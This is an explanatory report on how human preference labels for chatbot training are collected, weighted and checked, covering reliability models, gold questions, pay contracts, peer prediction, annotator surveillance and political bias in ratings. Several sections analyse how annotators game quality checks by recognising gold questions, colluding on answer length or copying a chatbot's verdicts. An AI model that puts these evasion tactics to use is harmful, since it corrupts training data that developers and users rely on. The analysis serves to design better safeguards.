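An annotator who is right 90% of the time agrees with one who is right 60% of the time on 58% of comparisons. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%. So in a group of one careful annotator and two careless ones, each careless annotator agrees most often with the careful one. The three agreement rates between pairs are enough to solve for all three annotators' accuracies, as long as everyone does better than chance.

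Huang and colleagues keep a small table for each annotator, rather than a single accuracy score, recording how often the person answers "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible true answer. The table shows habits such as calling everything a tie. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer on a shuffled screen gets roughly the same row of figures whatever the true answer is, so their clicks have almost no influence on the result. The procedure always converges, but the solution it reaches may only be better than similar ones, not the best overall, so a bad first guess can lead to a bad result.

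### How much more should an accurate annotator count?

When annotators choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the annotator is right. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If one 90% annotator chooses A and five 60% annotators choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 2.03, although a majority vote would choose B.

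The logarithm comes from multiplying odds. The 90% annotator's vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 9. Each 60% annotator's vote for B multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, so five of these votes multiply them by about 7.6. The combined odds are 9 to 7.6 in favor of A, or a 54% chance that A is better. A sixth vote for B from a 60% annotator would make B more likely to be better.

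An annotator who answers by coin flip gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, because their answers, when reversed, are as informative as those of someone who is right 90% of the time.

The weights depend on estimates of each annotator's accuracy, which can be unreliable when the annotator has labelled few comparisons. An annotator who has matched the consensus on all of their first five comparisons has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and the formula would give them infinite weight. In Huang and colleagues' data, the annotators with the lowest estimated reliability were mostly people who had labelled very few comparisons.

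### Training on uneven labels

In July 2026 Huang and colleagues built these ideas into a chatbot training method called RGPO. It uses the Dawid-Skene procedure to determine which answer won each comparison, and drops ties. It then weights each remaining comparison by how far the reliable annotators agreed. With five equally reliable annotators, the agreement score is 1 for a 5-to-0 vote, 0.28 for 4 to 1 and 0.03 for 3 to 2. RGPO compresses these scores so that even a perfectly split comparison keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

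One of the two datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Their average estimated reliability was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among "A", "tie" and "B". Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. These differences can't be treated as differences in attention, because annotators with unusual tastes also score low.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this data with DPO and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 43.7% with ordinary majority labels and 46.6% with RGPO. RGPO's win rate fell to 45.4% without the agreement weighting and to 42.5% without the Dawid-Skene step, which is lower than with majority labels, so most of the gain came from the better labels.

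Some of the gain may come just from discarding doubtful comparisons. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under the ordinary vote. Dropping the comparisons that annotators had marked as least certain instead raised the win rate to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. However, discarding contested comparisons also removes honest disagreement.

Other results were mixed. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RGPO slightly lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score, from 78.2% to 77.1%. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, it roughly doubled one Llama model's win rate on a test of conversation, from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the same model had scored 31.6% before any of this training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators either. The researchers treated everyone who gave the first label on a comparison as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so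 on. The reliability scores for HelpSteer2 therefore don't describe real individuals.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Majority voting, Dawid-Skene, accuracy weighting and RGPO all assume that annotators' errors are independent given the right answer. In the earlier example, one careful annotator was right 90% of the time and two careless ones were each right 60% of the time. If the careless two both pick the longer response, they always give the same answer, so their errors are not independent.

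The pair now win every majority vote. Dawid-Skene starts from those votes, and since the pair always match them, it scores both as 100% accurate. The careful annotator, though the most accurate, agrees with the pair on only 58% of comparisons and so scores 58%. Further rounds don't change the scores or the labels, 40% of which are wrong.

RGPO has the same limitation. If five hurried annotators all pick a worse answer because it is longer, RGPO counts their 5-to-0 vote as perfect agreement and gives that comparison the maximum weight.

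Partial overlap in annotators' errors also makes their average less precise. The average of n ratings whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, five annotators give about as much precision as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred give slightly less than two would.

Some overlap seems likely in practice. When annotators have five minutes for an hour's reading, everyone on the project has the same motive to judge by length or layout. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in their two datasets leaned in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain might shift many annotators' judgments together, either because they carry it over from moderating violent content for the same vendor or because the comparisons themselves are distressing. Outsiders can't easily test either idea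 because most public evidence on strain comes from moderation, and preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task.

### Showing annotators their mistakes

One way around this problem is to mix gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, in with the ordinary ones, so that annotators aren't judged only against each other. In the example above, a few gold questions where the shorter answer is clearly better would expose the careless pair. Gold questions are usually hidden, but Hettiachchi and colleagues revealed them. After submitting their boxes for a photograph, annotators learned that it had been a test and saw the correct boxes next to their own.

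The experiment used 140 photographs with between one and fourteen faces. The score was the average overlap between the annotator's boxes and the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Under the standard arrangement, annotators earned a flat fee for photographs with up to seven faces and a higher one for the rest, and they scored 73.7.

The researchers first tried to match pay or workload to effort, but none of these changes helped. Paying by the exact number of faces gave a score of 69.1. A low fee with a promised bonus gave 59.5, perhaps because annotators didn't trust the promise. Splitting photographs into pieces with at most three faces gave 67.5 or 71.7, depending on how the faces were marked, and letting annotators build on each other's boxes gave 55.6. Visible gold on one task in five raised the score to 75.5.

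The final version reached 79.3. It tested annotators often at the start and less often later, showed them their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked anyone who failed three tests in a row and had a low average. Most of the improvement came on the crowded photographs. Annotators spent less time per photograph than with the standard arrangement (168 seconds compared with 183), so the gain didn't come from working more slowly. Regular testing also stopped the decline with repetition, which continued when annotators were tested only at the start.

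Part of the gain may have come from less careful annotators leaving, since many annotators left after a few tasks once they met the tests. The pay experiments kept average pay at about four cents a face and changed only how annotators received it, so they can't show whether higher pay would help. The study also didn't test longer time limits. Hettiachchi and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people gave better answers when each task contained fewer items, which somewhat supports giving annotators less to do at once.

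Many preference comparisons have no correct answer, whereas a face has a correct outline. Visible gold could still teach an annotator facts, such as that bleach ruins wool. But on a question where careful people split 55–45, the "correct" answer would only be the developer's preference, and the feedback would train annotators to repeat it, creating the correlated errors that voting can't remove.

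## How do annotators game the checks that decide their pay, and what stops them?

The best-documented way for annotators to get paid without doing the work is to have a chatbot do it. Vendors ban this and remove people for it, but they have trouble proving it, and gold questions rarely catch it because a good chatbot answers them correctly. Gold questions work against guessing, as long as annotators can't recognise them and the pass mark is high. Screen monitoring catches some chatbot use, but it reduces annotators' privacy, which has led to complaints in four European countries.

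### Letting a chatbot do the work

In September 2026, three contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox about the ban on AI tools, and two of them said that colleagues had been removed for breaking it. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and did not enjoy the job. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using chatbots and that it removes people as soon as it confirms a violation. IBTimes Australia reported that some of the ChatGPT work pays over $50 an hour, so low pay may not explain every violation.

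In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews, later summarised by HuffPost Greece, with AI trainers who do the same thing. One trainer, using the name Alice, said every company she had worked for had clear rules against it and seemed to care, but she doubted they could stop it. In her experience, only the most careless get caught. She felt no guilt, and thought companies that want good data should offer good contracts instead of low pay and projects that end without warning.

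Another trainer, Carol, first used a chatbot to check her work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through one. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, which she has one chatbot write while a second makes the accompanying files. Her early use was self-interested, since secure pay would probably have removed her reason for it, but her later use looks more like saving effort.

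An older case involved cruder tricks, though contributors used chatbots there too. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, retells a June 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine into Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme in which specialists were supposed to train Google's models. According to internal documents obtained by Inc., between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

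Former contractors said that Scale couldn't catch all the spammers, so many still got paid, and that some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who approved contributors' work said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and recalled that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans also remove honest annotators and don't stop spammers in other countries.

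Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers. Both accounts could be partly right, because a vendor can pay for spam and still filter it out before delivery, but neither shows how much spam ended up in Google's training data.

One measured rate of chatbot use among general crowd workers dates from 2023, when the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology hired 44 people online and looked for signs of ChatGPT in what they submitted. It estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. The sample was small, no vendor had selected them to train a chatbot, and the figure is too old to serve as an estimate for 2026. More recent accounts establish that the practice continues but give no rate. One of Cox's contractors said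 that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could mean 1% or 20%.

Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that models trained on AI-generated content can suffer a dramatic loss of ability, known as model collapse. He thinks this is probably not happening in practice, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. But preference data can go wrong long before a model collapses, because annotators who copy the same chatbot repeat the same mistakes, as do the annotators described earlier who choose answers by length.

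### Why reviewers may not use AI detectors

On the OpenAI projects, some contractors review the work of others and look for AI use. Under a guideline that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "They are not reliable." Instead, they have to look at the overall pattern of someone's work for warning signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash and very fast completion. Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate their comments. The ban on detectors is a change from the Bulba Experts programme, where Scale advised supervisors to check submissions with the detector ZeroGPT.

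Even a fairly accurate detector of chatbot text would wrongly flag many honest annotators. Suppose annotators wrote 900 of 1,000 critiques themselves and a chatbot wrote the other 100. A detector that catches 90% of chatbot text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would flag 90 chatbot critiques and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged critiques would be the annotators' own work.

AI-text detectors are also useless for a plain preference comparison, because the annotator only clicks and writes nothing. The only evidence is which answer they chose and how long they took, and a fast reader may look the same as someone who copied a chatbot's choice.

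Human reviewers also mistake people's writing for AI output, because plenty of people use em dashes or repeat themselves. Under the same guideline, reviewers must not tell annotators why they suspect AI use, because knowing the reasons would make it easier to hide. This leaves a wrongly accused annotator with no specific charge to answer.

### Gold questions wear out

Gold questions avoid these disputes because they test whether the answer is right, however the annotator arrived at it. They work only while annotators can't tell them apart from ordinary tasks. Writing a gold question takes effort, so a vendor may use the same small set for months, while most ordinary comparisons go to only one or a few people. That repetition lets annotators identify the gold questions. Liu and colleagues warn that too small a set leaves the system open to manipulation, citing an attack on gold questions that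 Checco, Bates and Demartini described in 2018.

Suppose an annotator recognises a share r of the gold questions, answers those correctly, and guesses on everything else. Their expected score on the gold questions is

r + (1 − r)/2

Annotators who recognise 60% of the check questions and guess on the rest score 80%, even if their ordinary labels are coin flips. A vendor that weighted votes by measured accuracy would then give these labels a weight of 1.39, when the right weight is zero.

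The remedy is a larger set of test questions that the vendor keeps replacing. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions for each test. Showing annotators the correct answers afterwards helped in the face-marking experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues. However, it also means questions must be replaced sooner, because annotators can remember the answers or pass them on.

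### A bonus for passing the test

Liu and colleagues also analyzed how strategic annotators respond when their pay depends on gold questions. In their contract, everyone gets a base wage, and those who pass a test on n gold questions get a bonus. The developer can't observe effort directly, so it estimates the effort level that would make the annotator's answers to the gold questions most probable. Annotators know the rule before choosing how hard to work.

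In an invented example, an annotator chooses what share of the questions to read. They always get a gold question right if they read it, and get it right half the time if they guess. The pass mark is 80%, which is the average score of someone who reads 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. The bonus for passing is $20. Reading every question takes effort that the annotator values at $10, and reading fewer takes proportionally less. The annotator can't tell which questions are gold, so they read the same share of both kinds.

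An annotator who reads everything is guaranteed the bonus and ends up $10 better off. Reading slightly less saves effort and adds only a small risk of losing the bonus. The annotator does best by reading less until saving another dollar's worth of effort would lower the expected bonus by a dollar. That point depends on the number of gold questions.

| Gold questions | Share of questions it pays to read | Chance of missing the bonus |
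|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 79% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 72% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 0.4% |

Adding gold questions without changing anything else leads the annotator to read less. Luck affects the score less when there are more gold questions, so the annotator needs a smaller safety margin above the 60% of items they must read to reach the pass mark.

Raising the pass mark works much better than raising the bonus. With 50 gold questions, moving the pass mark from 80% to 90% raises the share worth reading from 79% to 93%, while doubling the bonus to $40 raises it only to 81%. But a high pass mark is fair only when the gold questions have clear answers. If fully careful annotators agree with the answer key 90% of the time, a 90% pass mark over 50 questions denies 38% of them the bonus.

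The chance of missing the bonus, shown in the last column of the table, falls surprisingly slowly. A hundred times as many gold questions cut it only to about a sixth. If the annotator had gone on reading 87% of the questions, it would have dropped to about 0.04% with 50 gold questions and to less than one in a billion with 200.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They study the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which is close to the chance of failing when nearly everyone passes. This variance shrinks exponentially as n grows if the annotator's effort is fixed, but if the annotator is strategic, even the best contract can guarantee only that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The formula follows roughly from these steps, where z is the annotator's safety margin in standard errors of the test score.

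1. Scores become more precise as n grows, with a standard error proportional to 1/√n. A small cut in effort therefore raises the chance of failing by an amount proportional to √n × e^(−z²/2).
2. The annotator cuts effort until this added risk just balances the effort saved. The saving doesn't depend on n, so e^(−z²/2) has to shrink like 1/√n, which means that z grows only like √(log n).
3. The chance of failing with a margin of z is roughly proportional to e^(−z²/2)/z. Putting in the results of step 2 gives 1/√n × 1/√(log n), or 1/√(n log n).

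The developer's loss shrinks at the same rate. Liu and colleagues measure this loss by comparing what the developer gets under the contract with what it would get if it could set the annotator's effort itself. It arises because annotators dislike risk (the example left this out for simplicity) and want compensation for the chance of losing a bonus through bad luck. Going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts the loss by a little over half.

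Real annotators may not be able to follow this strategy closely, because they would have to know where the pass mark is. Few in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found the standards completely clear. Vague standards make it harder to do just enough to pass, but they also make it harder for honest annotators to know what the vendor wants.

### Choosing the gold questions

Under the theory of Liu and colleagues, gold questions should have certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. If careful people split evenly on a question, their answers can't be distinguished from guesses. If gold questions look like ordinary tasks, annotators will behave the same way on both.

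They find such questions cheaply by running a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and selecting those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50–50. They tested this on six datasets that humans had already labelled. In most of the datasets, a Skywork reward model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where it was most certain. Human experts can then filter the selection.

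They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. They compared gold questions of this kind with attention checks that told people which option to choose. For each type, they measured the gap in accuracy on the ordinary comparisons between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold questions, which are harder to tell apart from the real work.

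This result is about telling good annotators from bad ones. It doesn't establish that the bonus contract makes anyone work harder.

The selection method has two weaknesses. First, the selected questions are easy for a reward model, so an annotator who copies a good chatbot's answers will probably pass. Second, the reward model's confidence may come from a bias, such as reward models' tendency to overrate lists. If the answer with the list wins in most of the selected questions, an annotator who always picks lists will look careful. The human experts could fix the second problem by including clear cases in which the shorter or plainer answer is better. They can't easily fix the first, because questions that are clear to every careful person tend to be easy for a chatbot too.

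### Paying for agreement

Gold questions need an answer key, which contested comparisons don't have. Peer prediction is a way to pay annotators without a key, by comparing their answers with other annotators' answers.

Paying annotators simply for agreeing with each other would reward them for not reading the answers. Suppose answer A always comes from a developer's newer model and B from an older one, the vendor doesn't shuffle them, and A is better in 70% of comparisons. If careful annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time and make errors independently, two of them agree on 68% of comparisons. Someone who always answers "A" without reading agrees with a careful annotator on 62%. Two people who always answer "A" agree every time, so they earn the most.

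Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

pay = agreement on the same comparison − agreement across different comparisons

For the second term, the vendor checks whether one annotator's answer to a comparison about, say, wine stains matches another annotator's answer to a comparison about tax. Reading carefully can't make these answers match more often, so their rate of agreement depends only on how often each annotator says "A".

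Each careful annotator answers "A" 62% of the time and "B" 38% of the time, so two of them agree across different comparisons 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time. They agree on the same comparison 68% of the time, so each earns 68 − 53 = 15 points. Someone who always answers "A" matches a careful annotator 62% of the time, both on the same comparison and across different ones, and therefore earns zero.

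The scheme relies on annotators learning about a comparison only by reading it. It fails when they share another signal. The next table adds two such signals: the length of the answers and a chatbot's verdict. Answer A is longer in half of the comparisons, regardless of quality. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the humans'.

| First annotator | Second annotator | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Pay in points |
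|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | Reads carefully | 68% | 53% | 15 |
| Always answers "A" | Reads carefully | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Always answers "A" | Always answers "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer | Reads carefully | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Copies a chatbot | Reads carefully | 68% | 53% | 15 |
| Copies a chatbot | Copies the same chatbot | 100% | 53% | 47 |

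Two annotators who agree to pick the longer answer earn more than three times as much as two who read. The vendor can make this collusion less profitable by pairing people at random, so that a small group of colluders is mostly paired with honest annotators and earns nothing. In this example, picking the longer answer pays better than reading only once about 23% of the annotators do it. They could reach that share without conspiring, because people in a hurry can each adopt the same rule independently.

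Random pairing does not protect against chatbot use. A chatbot user earns 15 points when paired with a careful reader, the same as they would earn by reading, and 47 when paired with someone who uses the same chatbot. Using a chatbot therefore never earns less than reading, and it earns more once a second person uses the same one, even if the two have never met. If chatbot use among annotators is anywhere near the 2023 estimate, paying by this formula would probably encourage it. Adding gold questions would expose the length-pickers but not the chatbot users.

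### Watching screens and checking faces

Answers alone may not reveal that an annotator used a chatbot, so vendors also monitor annotators as they work. In interviews summarised by HuffPost Greece, a trainer identified as Bob said he had used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and in them he could see ChatGPT open in another tab or minimised. Folder names on the desktop sometimes revealed AI use too. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

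Frequent screenshots are much more likely to catch chatbot use than occasional ones. If a chatbot is on the screen for 5% of a session, ten screenshots at random moments have a 40% chance of catching it at least once, and sixty have a 95% chance. Screenshots can't show anything that happens away from the screen.

Outlier, Scale AI's platform, takes about one screenshot a minute on the projects it monitors and sometimes records video, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), which describes the company's notice of 19 August 2026. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, notifications and information about people uninvolved in the work. Scale says that it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, that it may keep video for 90 days, and that the tool cannot access the webcam or microphone.

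Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automated detection, in severe cases after a single image. At one image a minute, an annotator who worked 30 hours a week under monitoring would have about a one-in-six chance of a false flag each week, even if the software wrongly flagged only one image in 10,000. Scale's notice, as Popular AI describes it, does not include an error rate, so the real risk could be much lower or higher.

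Identity checks are meant to catch cases where one person passes the entry requirements and another does the work. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy*, the company and its contractor Persona may collect selfies, video, images of identity documents and facial measurements, both at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". A check only at sign-up wouldn't stop someone from selling the account later.

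A trade in verified accounts does seem to exist. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to have "verified Outlier accounts" from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The investigators joined under a Spanish pseudonym, and another man soon contacted them, looking for someone in Spain to set up an account for him. They found no sign that Scale was connected to the group. Vendors' country bans may add to the demand, because people in excluded countries have no legitimate way to sign up. Someone on a bought account may still do careful work, but the vendor no longer knows who is doing it or whether they have the qualifications the client is paying for.

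On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each is on behalf of an individual worker, as Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead and each country's authority receives its own case. The complaints have three parts:

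- **Trackers.** Up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole session. Noyb also alleges that TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive personal data that they can use for advertising, as reported in The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*.
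- **Face checks.** Noyb says that Scale makes workers repeat Persona's checks without explanation, in breach of EU rules on biometric data.
- **Unanswered requests.** Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says that none received an answer.

Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. The company says in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that workers know about and consent to these practices. It also says workers switch on the screen recorder themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

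The argument about consent is weaker for the screen recorder than Scale's reply suggests. Popular AI points out that Scale's own notice relies on "legitimate interests" under EU data protection law, not consent. That legal ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers can refuse the recorder and stay on Outlier, but they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

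Fraud prevention is a good reason for only some of this monitoring. A screenshot can show that someone is pasting tasks into a chatbot, and a face check can show that someone else is using an account, but it is hard to see how an advertising tracker could do either. Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, an independent count of trackers on the site, lists Facebook trackers on 51% of observed pages and TikTok trackers on 47%. Those pages may include public ones that advertise the work to newcomers, so the count doesn't show whether the trackers also run during paid tasks.

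Scale could also reduce the temptation to cheat, without collecting any data, by changing bonuses for speed that reward workers who let a chatbot do the reading. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab for two years, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, as The Straits Times reports. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes for each task, and someone who worked for 12 would have less than four.

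## Do annotators deliberately steer models towards their own values, and can the rules prevent it?

Annotators' politics affect their ratings even when they answer honestly, and a model trained on those ratings picks up part of this effect. The evidence that annotators deliberately steer models is indirect. Some people change their answers when they learn an algorithm will use those answers, but the experiments that found this involved news sites and a bargaining game, not paid annotation. Rules for combining answers can remove much of what annotators gain by exaggerating, but they can't correct for honest annotators who mostly lean one way, or for a developer who writes its own values into the instructions.

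### Honest ratings that follow politics

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 online posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people. More conservative raters found those five less racist. The correlation was −0.44, so politics accounted for about 19% of the variation between raters, and agreement with a set of racist beliefs accounted for about a third. But conservatives were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

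None of this suggests that anyone lied. Sap and colleagues wanted people's own perceptions and gave them no definition of racism to apply.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, examined how such differences carry over into trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Conservatives rated the answers 27% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness and 27.9% higher for sensitivity, though these figures come from an ordinal regression and so presumably describe the odds of a higher rating. Politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

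The researchers then trained seven language models on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and, separately, on the same number of conservatives' ratings. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness. This gap is more than half the size of the 8-point gain from training an untrained model on everyone's ratings. Toxicity did not differ significantly. Another AI model assigned the scores, and its scoring may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

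Politics explains only part of the disagreement. When annotators rated toxicity, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Ali and colleagues also told participants that their ratings would help train future models. Some may have adjusted their answers for that reason, but everyone got the same message, so the study can't show how many did.

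### Do people change their answers when they have influence?

To detect deliberate steering, researchers need to compare people who know their answers will have an effect with people who don't. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 984 Americans to rate their trust in 30 news sites: ten mainstream, ten hyper-partisan and ten that published mostly false stories. Half of them first read that the overall results would go to Facebook to help show content from trusted sites to more users. Anyone in this half who wanted to help their own side could have overrated partisan sites they didn't trust.

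The message had no significant effect on average trust or on the gap between mainstream sites and the rest, but it did make the ratings slightly more polarised politically. (Epstein and colleagues used the word "slightly" in the preprint but dropped it from the published abstract.) The averages may have held steady because Democrats and Republicans, who split the sample 56% to 44%, pulled in opposite directions. Annotators who nearly all leaned the same way would not cancel each other out.

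Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied a setting closer to AI training in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. In five studies, people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums were only $1 to $6, according to WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI.

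This only partly fits the ideological motive in the two-question test. These players continued even when it lost them money, as the test predicts, but they also continued after losing their influence, perhaps out of habit. Players who reject an unfair offer are also making a decision, not reporting a judgment, so their rejection isn't a false report. Many people who would give up a dollar to teach an AI fairness might still refuse to call the worse of two answers better.

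Neither experiment involved annotators on a commercial project. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical paper on the subject, raises the possibility that annotators "might systematically misreport preferences" but doesn't describe a case. One annotator Cox interviewed chose the worst output on purpose, but the aim was sabotage. A lack of known cases would prove little, because a misreported political judgment looks just like an honest opinion.

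### When an annotator's own values are part of the job

Whether annotators should apply their own values depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the wider population.

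| Role | What the annotator should report | Do their own values belong in the answer? | One of Coyne's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would say | No | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | No | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community | What people there think | Yes, if the annotator is part of a representative sample | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
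| Authority | How the model should behave | Yes | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

The same answer can be honest when an annotator is asked for a personal reaction and false when the annotator is asked to apply a policy. Suppose a company's policy allows a joke that an annotator finds offensive. The annotator should answer yes to "Does this joke offend you?", but answering yes to "Does this joke break company policy?" out of distaste is misreporting.

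Developers often leave the annotator's role unclear. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views, and suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators often disagree. Some apparent ideological bias may therefore come from annotators who misjudged what the developer wanted.

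An annotator who secretly overrides company policy on the public's behalf can't claim authority in Coyne's sense, which requires a random or representative selection of annotators and probably the developer's consent. Coyne compares annotators who do have this authority to a small legislature. Legislators often vote tactically, and few people would call that lying, so exaggeration is harder to condemn in this role than in the others, though it still gives one annotator more influence than the rest.

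The role also determines which checks make sense. Gold questions with answers written by the developer suit extension. Measures of agreement between annotators suit extension and questions of fact. When a developer wants to know the range of public opinion, both checks do harm, because honest people with minority views tend to fail them.

### Values written into the instructions

Developers can steer a model far more effectively than annotators can. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers said of InstructGPT, "We are aligning to our preferences", in a passage that Coyne quotes. They wrote the guidelines, settled borderline cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cut-off at 75%. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers that year mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement.

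If 55% of annotators prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B, about 9% of annotators would have to steer together towards B to reverse the majority, but a guideline that tells everyone to prefer B would reduce A's share to zero if they all obeyed. Selection can also reverse the majority without any instruction. If an entry test turned away half of the applicants who prefer A, A's share among those remaining would be 38%.

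Annotators who follow such a guideline aren't misreporting, because they are answering the question the developer asked. The developer also has a better claim to set the model's values than one annotator acting in secret. Coyne argues that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to users, especially in matters of style, and that extension leaves the developer responsible for the results. But Coyne would prefer a representative group to decide on political controversies, and warns against collecting judgments by extension and then presenting them as those of the public or independent experts, which would make the developer seem to share responsibility for any harm while keeping most of the control.

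Replacing the annotators with an AI doesn't remove this influence. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers by a list of principles, so whoever writes the principles influences the trained model's values. In a later variant, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles.

### Why exaggeration pays

When annotators' own preferences are supposed to count, the developer has to combine them somehow, and averaging has advantages. Ali and colleagues reduced their models' toxicity score by 0.229 when they trained on the average rating of each answer, compared with 0.158 when they used the majority's rating. They conclude that majority voting discards useful information contained in annotators' disagreement.

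But an average rewards people who exaggerate. Suppose five annotators say how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, and they want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The model takes the mean, which is 4. If the annotator who wants 6 reports 16 instead, the total rises from 20 to 30 and the mean becomes 6.

A limited scale restrains this but doesn't stop it. If answers must lie between 0 and 10, the same annotator can report 10 and raise the mean to 4.8, which gives the others a reason to respond. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite a theorem for the case where everyone has a different favourite value and dislikes outcomes more the further they are from it. In equilibrium, people who want more than the final mean report the maximum, people who want less report the minimum, and at most one person reports anything in between.

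In the example, the annotators who want 5 and 6 both report 10, and the other three report 0. Nobody reports what they want, and the mean is still 4 only because of where the scale happens to end. On a scale from 0 to 20, the reports would settle at 0, 0, 0, 5 and 20, with a mean of 5.

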